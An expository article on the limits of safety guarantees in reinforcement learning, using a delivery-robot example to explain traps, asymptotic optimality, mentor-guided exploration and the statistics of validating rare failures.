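# Limits on safety guarantees in reinforcement learning

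## What does safety mean for an agent that learns by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run, without being given worked examples of the right decision. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list uses from Go and chess to traffic signals and satellite docking, and add that most applications up to then were simulations that took no account of safety.

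Mistakes do no harm when an agent is learning chess, but a machine that learns by trial and error around people could injure them. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives a widely used definition of it as learning to earn the highest expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints is important "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The definition therefore covers safety during training, after it, or both, and a method that keeps a system safe after training may not do so during training.

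### A robot, a building and a staircase

A delivery robot on wheels starts work, without a map, in an office building that has a lift and an open staircase. The learning system that steers the robot is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with, including people, is the *environment*. At each time step the agent observes the *state* (where the robot is, what it carries, how much charge is left) and chooses an *action*, such as rolling forward or turning left. The environment then passes into a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, such as 10 points for a delivered parcel and minus 1 for each minute on the way. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) defines the agent's *policy* as the mapping from states to actions. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

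The standard model of all this is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action and not on how the robot got there. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

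$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent does not know the probabilities, so it cannot simply compute a good policy. It has to *explore*, that is, try actions whose consequences are uncertain to learn about them. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent usually takes the action that looks best so far, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. Suppose ε is 0.1, the robot has four actions, and it already rates some other action above rolling forward. Then it has a 2.5 per cent chance of rolling over the edge each time it makes a decision at the top of the stairs. A fall ends the deliveries, so the agent has an incentive to learn to keep away. But García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring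 at random must visit an undesirable state before it can mark that state as undesirable.

### Safe during training, or safe at the end

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common mistake to treat safety as a single concept, and lists safety during training and safety in deployment as separate requirements with separate methods. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a method for updating a policy without losing its safety, counts a policy as safe if its *greedy* deployment, in which the agent always takes its top-rated action, picks a safe action in every state where unsafe actions exist. A robot can meet that definition and still fall down the stairs during training if one in ten of its actions is random.

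García and Fernández classify safe reinforcement learning methods by what they change. Some change the objective, so that the agent maximises the worst possible return, the return minus a penalty for risk, or the return subject to a constraint, instead of the expected return. García and Fernández reproduce an example that Matthias Heger published in 1994, in which one policy has an expected return of 311 but a worst outcome of 44, while another always returns 310 (the figures omit a small term that the policies share). An agent that maximises the expected return chooses the first policy for one extra point on average, while an agent that maximises the worst return chooses the second.

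Other methods change how the agent explores but leave its objective alone. Some use outside knowledge, as when a person drives the robot round the building before it starts, or a teacher takes over when the agent asks for help. Others use a measure of risk to steer the agent away from some actions while it learns. García and Fernández admit that the distinction between the two groups is loose, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

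Their division is useful because it roughly matches the two periods. Most methods that change the objective are designed to produce a safe final policy and do little to keep the agent safe while it learns. For instance, Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 method subtracts a penalty for the probability of ending in an error state. To estimate that probability, the agent has to enter error states repeatedly, so the robot would have to fall down the stairs several times. García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid all undesirable situations unless it has some knowledge from a source other than its own interaction with that environment.

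Developers often train robots in simulators, where an agent can fall ten thousand times without breaking anything, even before the robot is built. According to *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), the need for extensive and possibly unsafe interaction confines today's best agents to simulated environments. But a policy that is safe in a simulator may not be safe in the real world. If the simulated landing is always dry, the agent may learn to brake ten centimetres from the edge, and the robot will then slide when the real landing is wet from cleaning. Yang, in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many real problems have no simulator of sufficient fidelity. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, includes surgery and rescue work among the tasks where a simulation may miss the intricacies of the physical world.

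The distinction between training and deployment also becomes less clear once the robot is operating in the building. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a system's dynamics are uncertain, so are the consequences of any action, which makes every interaction in a sense exploratory and means it may end in catastrophe. This risk remains after the robot stops taking random actions, because it still doesn't know exactly what its actions will do.

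### Traps, and why the theory leaves them out

A robot that can roll down stairs but not up gets stuck at the bottom until somebody carries it back, even if it lands undamaged. A state from which the agent cannot return to where it was is a *trap*. Kosoy defines traps in terms of *regret*, the difference between the reward the best policy would have collected and the reward the agent did collect. In a trap, regret grows in proportion to time. If a well-run robot earns 50 points a day and a stranded one earns none, the stranded robot falls behind by 50 points every day and cannot make up the loss later.

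An environment without traps is *ergodic*. As Moldovan and Abbeel use the word in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), this means that the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy, or informally that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Other papers use the word differently. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) reserves it for environments in which every fixed policy keeps returning to every state, which is a much stronger condition. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) applies it to the stream of rewards rather than the reachability of states.

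Most of the standard guarantees for exploration hold only in ergodic environments. The algorithms favor states that the agent has rarely visited, or actions that it has rarely tried, until it has seen enough of everything to be confident of the best policy. The proof that the agent ends up with a good policy depends on this thoroughness, but in an environment with traps, the same thoroughness leads the agent into them. Kosoy notes that algorithms built to achieve low regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that authors presented ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all of learning theory still assumes,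 explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error.

The assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes is not always stated. Some theories divide time into episodes and return the agent to its starting point after each one, as if a caretaker carried the robot back to its charging dock every night. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes human intervention in the model as an action the agent can take to call for help. The assumption is less visible when it is built into how regret is measured. Plaut and colleagues describe a type of regret that compares the agent only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. By that measure, a robot that has fallen down the stairs is performing optimally if it can no longer do anything better.

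### Four rival definitions

Traps and harms overlap but are not the same. A robot that takes a ramp down into a storeroom and cannot get back up is trapped but has hurt nobody, while one that knocks over a visitor and drives on has caused harm without being trapped. So it matters which of the two a definition of safety is about, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call the term "safe RL" heavily overloaded, and García and Fernández found that methods with different safety objectives produce different "safe" policies.

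The simplest definition labels some states unsafe and counts an agent as safe if it never enters them. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, are concerned with states or transitions that can lead to damage. *SafeAdapt* describes the division of states into safe and unsafe regions as still common. This definition is easy to state and check, but Moldovan and Abbeel constructed a small MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same state and action, and differ in how often they go through the risky part. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping each time it crosses a wet landing. A single crossing may be acceptable, but over a thousand crossings the chance of at least one slip is about 63 per cent. The landing can't be labelled simply safe or unsafe, because the risk depends on the policy.

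A constrained MDP can define safety as a limit on how often undesirable events occur. Besides the reward, the agent receives a *cost* each time a specified event occurs, say 1 whenever a robot bumps into a person, and it must keep the total under a limit. The limit normally applies to the expected total, so the robot may still bump into people as long as it does so seldom enough on average.

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. Their example is a novice pilot of a toy helicopter, who at first flies so low that shutting down the engine still gives a safe landing. Under this definition, the delivery robot would go only where it could, with high probability, find its way back to the dock. This keeps it off the stairs without anyone having labelled them, provided that its model of the building is accurate enough. The definition does not protect the visitor, because the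 robot can knock the visitor over and still return to the dock.

Avoiding dangerous states is not enough on its own to protect the machine, and neither is making sure it can return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) showed this with a simulated rover exploring 120 by 70 metres of terrain with a crater and a hill. A version that avoided dangerous states but ignored the way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked only whether it could return, and according to its model every state was reachable, including the crater. The version that checked both explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach.

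Under the broadest definition, an agent is safe if it does what people want. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez argue that an agent cannot be safe if its objective differs from the true objective of the task, however good the algorithm. The robot earns its 10 points when a parcel leaves its tray at the right door. It might learn to tip parcels out at speed, or to wedge a fire door open because that saves a minute. It could do either while keeping off the stairs, staying within its bump allowance and always being able to go home, but it would not be doing what people want. This definition is the closest to the ordinary meaning of "safety" and the hardest to turn into a theorem, because nobody has written down everything that the people in the building want. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also require a way for humans to intervene, though they doubt that an emergency stop on its own makes an agent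 safe.

### Absolute safety and conditional guarantees

*Absolute safety* would be certainty that no harm of any kind will occur, during or after learning, in any environment. A *conditional guarantee* is a proof that, under certain assumptions, the agent avoids a specified harm or keeps its probability below a stated figure. Even conditional guarantees are less common than the field's name suggests. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) surveyed the methods that do offer proofs, and they state that most approaches to safe reinforcement learning do not guarantee safety.

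Plaut and colleagues study an agent that starts with no prior knowledge in an environment that may contain traps and never resets, but can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that over a long enough run, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero. This is a strong result because most theory provides no guarantees in this setting. It requires a mentor who answers, and what the agent learns in one state must carry over to similar states. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's own performance, so if the mentor would have driven a robot down the stairs, the agent can do the same and still meet the standard.

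Nobody has offered an absolute guarantee of safety. *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning* (Pecka and Svoboda, 2014), a survey of methods for robots that must explore unknown states, says in its abstract that absolute safety is "apparently" unachievable in the continuous and random real world. The word probably means "evidently" here, since another version of the abstract has "It is apparent that", but the claim is a remark in an abstract and not a proof.

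Randomness and continuity can each make safety hard to guarantee. In a random environment, the same action in the same state can have different results, and Moldovan and Abbeel accept that there is typically a tiny but nonzero chance that an unlucky sequence of events breaks the system. In a continuous environment, a robot never stands in exactly the same place twice, so it always has to assume that similar places behave alike, which may be wrong. Neither property is always dangerous, since randomness may only make a lift arrive late, and a building the robot moves through continuously may be all on one floor, with no stairs to fall down. Keeping the robot parked doesn't guarantee safety either, because it may be blocking a fire exit.

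Showing that safety guarantees in reinforcement learning are limited requires proof that no method could do better, not just examples of failure. An agent without outside knowledge faces unavoidable risk because it cannot distinguish harmful actions from useful ones until somebody has tried them. Knowledge and experience reduce that risk, but they rely on estimates, which can be wrong. If a robot has a one in a thousand chance of slipping each time it crosses a landing, it has a 37 per cent chance of crossing a thousand times without a slip, and a guarantee calculated from that clean record will overstate its safety. A guarantee also covers only the risks it specifies. A proof that the robot will never enter the staircase does not cover a newly installed glass door or a visitor who moves the robot's markers.

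## Can an agent explore an unknown environment without risk?

An agent cannot explore an unknown environment without risk unless it has outside knowledge. This can be proved with an example. Suppose the delivery robot earns 50 points a day on the routes it knows, and one corridor ends in a ramp it has never taken. In building A, the ramp is a shortcut that would let the robot earn 60 points a day. Building B looks exactly the same, but its ramp leads down to a storeroom where the robot would be trapped and earn nothing.

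Until the robot takes the ramp, both buildings give it the same observations. So whatever rule it follows, random or not, the probability $p$ that it ever takes the ramp is the same in both. Compared with the best policy for each building, it loses on average about $50p$ points a day in B and at least $10(1-p)$ in A. Setting $p$ to one sixth minimizes the larger of these losses, but the robot still loses more than 8 points a day on average in either building. A faster computer would not help, because nothing the robot sees before taking the ramp distinguishes the buildings. Unless someone tells it beforehand which building it is in, it must either avoid the ramp and give up the possible gain or take the risk.

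Kosoy gives an even simpler version, in which the agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. Every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It is harder than the ramp because the agent has no known route to fall back on and must guess.

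An agent with a harmless fallback can avoid catastrophe, but it may still forgo a lot of reward by using it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that faces a new situation at each of $T$ steps. The agent can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it learned earlier, which gives a reward of at most 1 but can cause an arbitrarily large loss. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what reward it would have received by committing. Suppose every situation is at distance $T$ from anything familiar, and a coin flip determines whether committing always gives 1 or always gives $1 - LT$, where $L$ limits how fast rewards can change with distance. An agent that ever commits has an even chance of losing $LT - 1$ in a single step, while an agent that never commits has an even chance of forgoing a reward of 1 at every step. In both cases, the agent's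 expected regret grows in proportion to $T$.

When situations are instead drawn from one fixed distribution, familiar ones keep recurring, and Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero. It abstains unless the situation is close enough to a familiar one that a mistake would be tolerable. The two-world argument does not apply because the agent knows from the start that its old policy works in the most familiar situation, that similar situations give similar rewards, and that abstaining is always safe. A robot on a flat floor can usually abstain by stopping, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

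### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

The ramp argument shows that every algorithm does badly somewhere, but it can't be used to predict what will happen to a given agent in a given building. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result that can, for agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. Roughly, this means that the agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up.

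To state the standard exactly, let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. The value $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from then on in environment $\nu$, scaled so that the highest possible value is 1. $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the best value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

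$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. Computable environments can change over time or never repeat a state.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two levers, one that pays out two thirds of the time and one that pays out one third of the time. The probability that a strongly optimal agent pulls the better lever must approach 1. A weakly optimal agent may keep deliberately pulling the worse lever forever, as long as the share of time it spends doing so approaches zero.

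Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so a robot stuck in the storeroom meets them. They are much weaker than low regret, the goal that leads standard algorithms into traps, but Cohen and colleagues show that they lead agents into traps too.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called *No Heaven*. Under this assumption, no course of action leads to a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. The environment may still give the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't give nearly the maximum almost all the time. The assumption is needed because an agent that knew it had reached such a heaven could stop exploring.

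The main step is the paper's "Try Everything" lemma. It states that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow every computable course of action infinitely often from any situation that recurs forever and that a program can recognise.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot presses an unmarked button in the lift seven times and then never again, although it keeps using the lift. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eighth press, then pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is implausible but computable, so the robot has to become optimal there too. Because the robot never presses the button an eighth time, it makes the same observations and behaves identically in both environments. In the imagined one, a single press on any later ride would give the robot a value of 1. Under the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays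 below 1 by some margin, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal, which is a contradiction. The argument works for any finite number of presses. Cohen and colleagues extend it to courses of action that take several steps, using induction on the number of steps.

The theorem follows quickly. Let $E$ be any event, such as a fall that destroys the robot. Suppose that some recognisable situation recurs forever from which a certain course of action, followed for $k$ steps, brings about $E$ with probability at least $p$. By the lemma the robot follows that course infinitely often. The chance that $E$ still hasn't happened after $N$ separate attempts is at most

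$$(1-p)^N,$$

which goes to zero. With $p$ at 1 per cent, a thousand attempts leave the robot about one chance in 23,000 of being intact. The only alternative is that such situations stop recurring, in which case $E$ has become *inaccessible*. So for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment without a heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents. For them the dangerous situation must recur in a positive share of all steps, so a danger that the agent meets ever more rarely falls outside the result.

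Cohen and colleagues leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition. They call an agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They reason that people and autopilots with normal abilities can always find some way to destroy themselves, so an agent that cannot must have lost a great deal of capacity. They exempt chess programs, which never had such a capacity.

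For a single named harm, however, inaccessibility can be desirable. If a railing keeps the robot off the stairs, the fall is inaccessible and the theorem holds without any damage. The railing would have to survive everything the robot can do, since the lemma also covers attempts to dismantle it. The theorem also gives no rate, so it does not rule out a robot that works for ten years and is taken out of service before its exploration damages it.

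### Giving up the demand

An obvious objection is that nobody needs an agent that performs optimally in every computable environment. The proof depends on environments in which, for example, the eighth press of a button brings high reward forever, and an engineer would be willing to exclude those. The proof fails if the agent doesn't have to become optimal in them.

Cohen and colleagues largely agree. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and he recalls realising then that he could not be asymptotically optimal. The paper presents the theorem as a reason for researchers to look for a different goal. It also defends using such a broad class of environments, because the real world is not a fully observable process with finitely many states. If the result held only for such processes, one could hope that the danger would disappear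 as AI advanced. An agent needs prior knowledge to justify excluding any environments, which brings back the problem of the ramp.

Plaut and colleagues object to asymptotic optimality for the opposite reason, that it demands too little, since even an agent that goes to Hell counts as a success. Both criticisms are right, because an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep taking risks for as long as it exists, and the standard does not penalize it when one of them ruins it.

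What an agent does once it is free of the demand can be seen in an example that Cohen and colleagues work out for a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to the possible environments and maximises its expected reward. Action 0 always pays one half. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ onwards, or else it never pays. The agent gives probability one half to "never" and

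$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, so the chance that action 1 pays from the outset is one quarter. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries action 1 once, at step 0, and stays with it only if it pays. With probability 0.25 it then earns 1 forever. With probability 0.75 it earns nothing on the first step and one half on every later step, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The total is

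$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

so it pays to explore. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and earns nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Another try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5, and the agent stops exploring for good. If action 1 in fact starts to pay at step 150, the agent will never find out. It has accepted a chance of about 1 in 103 of missing a better life, and it is not asymptotically optimal.

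Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, and it is, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. Nothing in the example is dangerous, and the agent stops because it expects another try to lose more reward than it gains. If action 1 also had a probability $q$ of being fatal and yielding no reward ever after, the first try would be worth $(1-q) \times 0.5875$, which exceeds 0.5 as long as $q$ is below about 15 per cent. A Bayesian agent that put its chance of destruction at one in ten would therefore go ahead. If its prior gave the fatal possibility too little weight, it would go ahead having underestimated the risk.

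Some exploration carries little risk. A robot that doesn't know which of two flat corridors is faster can try both if it already has good reason to believe that neither can strand or damage it. Much useful learning is of this type. But a new robot in a new building doesn't yet have grounds for believing the corridors are safe.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

People get much of that confidence from other people. Cohen and colleagues compare the situation to childhood, when parents keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. They propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. To learn something, it hands control to a mentor, who chooses the actions while Mentee observes. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

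The difficulty is to decide when to hand over control. Mentee maintains one probability distribution over possible environments and another over possible policies of the mentor. It calculates how much it expects those distributions to change if the mentor acts for the next $m$ steps, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Write $G_{m,k}$ for the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring. The probability that it defers at step $t$ is

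$$\beta = \sum_{m \ge 1} w_m \sum_{0 \le k < m,\ k \le t} \min\left(1, \frac{\eta\, G_{m,k}}{m}\right), \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},$$

where the constant $\eta$ sets how readily it asks. Counted once for every term of the double sum, the weights $w_m$ add up to at most 1, so $\beta$ is a proper probability. The sum over $k$ keeps the probability up after a promising start, so that the mentor has a fair chance of acting for all $m$ steps.

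Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and its long-run value is at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would gain information without limit, which is impossible. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch if its own policy earned less. The result requires that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that Mentee's planning horizon does not grow without limit.

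The test environment for Mentee was a 10 by 10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step forever. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents: Inq, BayesExp and an agent based on Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor in 6.7 per cent of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

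That outcome is hardly surprising, because an agent that enters four unfamiliar cells on its way to a dispenser, with no hint of what they contain, has only a 41 per cent chance of avoiding traps in all four. Only Mentee had a mentor with a complete map of the traps, so the experiment mainly shows how much the map helped. It also shows that the mentor need not be good at the task. Mentee's mentor moved at random while avoiding traps, yet Mentee learned where the reward was and then outperformed it. The main results come from a single random seed, although the paper reports similar results for several others.

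The mentor does have to be harmless. Mentee can still learn from a mentor who drives into the storeroom, but only after the mentor has taken it there. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise choosing a mentor to suit the danger, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. They concede that an overseer who only vetoes dangerous actions would be a better solution than Mentee if one could trust the overseer to recognise such actions as they arise, but they doubt that one could in many complex environments. A disastrous series of actions may be so long and unfamiliar that a person would never perform it, but would also fail to recognise the danger when a machine began it.

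A perfect mentor makes only Mentee's exploration safe. The paper acknowledges that Mentee can still generalise badly and destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs. The performance guarantee does not rule this out, because it compares Mentee with how well the mentor would do from Mentee's current position. If Mentee has just driven into the storeroom and cannot get out, the guarantee still holds because the mentor could not get out either.

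*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that closes part of this gap by being pessimistic about what it does not know. If it is pessimistic enough, it avoids causing any event that has never happened before, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers like. This guarantee covers unprecedented disasters up to a chosen level of complexity, and nobody has to define what a disaster is. The agent still performs at least as well as its mentor. But it is computationally feasible only when the set of environments it considers is very simple, and the guarantee does not cover disasters that have happened before.

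### An advisor and a list of hypotheses

Kosoy obtains a stronger guarantee by starting the agent with more knowledge. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes an environment with finitely many states and how an advisor behaves in it. At each step, the agent can act itself or delegate to the advisor and observe the result. The advisor must never take an action that enters a trap, and in every state it must have more than some minimum probability of taking the best action.

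The agent uses these conditions to recognise safe actions. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor.

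The result bounds ordinary regret, which is measured from the start and so includes all the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap. If the agent plans over a horizon of $H$ steps, its regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $H^{1/4}$. Leaving constants aside, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps would lose 1,000 steps' worth of reward and delegate about ten times. Its performance also approaches that of the best policy, not just the advisor's.

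However, large constants can make the regret bound uninformative unless the horizon is very long. The bound contains the number of hypotheses raised to the power 3/2, among other factors. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who picks the best action just over a tenth of the time, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the horizon passes about 32 million steps, even if the one constant that the theorem leaves unspecified equals 1. The agent also has a small risk of entering a trap. To become independent of the advisor, it discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and it can discard the true one by bad luck. If the agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, the chance of discarding the true one is roughly $N$ times the threshold.

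Designers can't usually list every environment an agent might face. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start from demonstrations instead. They consider a teacher's knowledge indispensable in large, dangerous tasks, both because of the danger and because random exploration is inefficient. An agent exploring at random spends much of its time in regions that a good policy never visits. In a large enough task it may never reach the useful regions, and a real robot cannot gather as much experience as random exploration needs.

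Their algorithm first copies a baseline policy that is safe but mediocre, storing pairs of states and actions as cases. It then adds small random changes to the copied actions in search of improvements. If the agent reaches a state too far from every stored case, it treats the state as risky and lets the baseline policy bring it back. The size of the random changes determines how much risk the agent takes. García and Fernández observe that with no random changes, the robot never falls off the cliff and the helicopter never crashes, but the agent never discovers a better behaviour. This is the same choice as at the ramp, but an engineer can adjust it. The method has no bound like Kosoy's, and it depends on the baseline policy being able to recover from unfamiliar states.

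### How often the agent has to ask

A mentor's time is limited, so the agent should ask for help less and less often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that this is not safe in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe also goes to zero, even though the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

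The construction combines many tiny risks. Each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two actions. The construction divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and the constant that limits how sharply risk can change is 1. Each mistake then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent can ask about no more than a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It guesses wrongly about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of surviving all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

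The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. For that case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that asks for help whenever a situation is unlike those it has already asked about. As the number of steps grows, its total extra risk of catastrophe and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero. The algorithm relies on the assumption that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The result covered only survival, and the paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no resets.

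In 2025 Plaut and colleagues showed that it could, under similar assumptions. Their proof splits the agent's regret into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the loss from ending up in worse states. Any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both losses small. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this one compares the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state but acts on its own. If the mentor goes to Heaven while the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is nearly as large as it can be.

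The agent becomes self-sufficient very slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, the bound on the number of questions grows with the number of steps $T$ as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

For $n = 10$ and a million steps, this comes to about 530,000 questions, or more than one every two steps, ignoring constant factors. The rate would fall to one question every ten steps only after $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Besides asking many questions, it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which they describe as a major open problem. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would reduce the number of questions considerably, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole state space by asking.

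Such guarantees are relative to the mentor, so Plaut and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They write that if no such mentor exists for an application, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

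## How much safety can a finite record of experience prove?

A mentor who is almost always safe helps an agent only if someone can tell that the mentor is that safe. The most direct evidence of a mentor's or an agent's safety is its record. But a short calculation shows that a clean record proves less than it seems to.

Suppose the delivery robot has a probability $p$ of falling at each step, always the same and unaffected by earlier steps. It gets through one step without a fall with probability $1-p$, and through $N$ steps with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one fall is therefore

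$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. Let $p$ be one in a million. The robot then has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100,000 steps without a fall. Its chance of completing the next ten million steps without one is about 1 in 22,000. Nine out of ten robots with this defect would pass a 100,000-step trial, and almost all of them would fall later.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, derives the same formula for programs that control aircraft and reactors. Such programs often run 10 to 100 times a second. At ten steps a second, the robot's trial would take less than three hours, and the next ten million steps would take about twelve days.

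### The rule of three

In practice the testers know the record and want to find $p$. Suppose they have seen $N$ independent trials without a failure. A large $p$ would make such a record unlikely, so they can rule out every value of $p$ that would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

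By the *rule of three*, $N$ trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/N$. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about $4.6/N$.

If a robot takes 100,000 steps without falling, the upper limit on its fall rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3 in 100,000 steps. At that rate, it would still have an average of 300 falls in the next ten million steps. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million steps without a fall. A robot whose true rate is exactly one in a million would pass that test only 5 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, its true rate must be about 28 times lower than one in a million.

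Small risks add up over many episodes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from aviation, where the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

A designer can keep the total risk over $N$ future episodes below 5 per cent by keeping the risk per episode below $0.05/N$, because the chance of any failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even when the episodes are not independent. But by the rule of three, showing that the risk is that low takes about $60N$ episodes without a failure, or sixty years of failure-free testing for each year of operation.

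### When failures must be very rare

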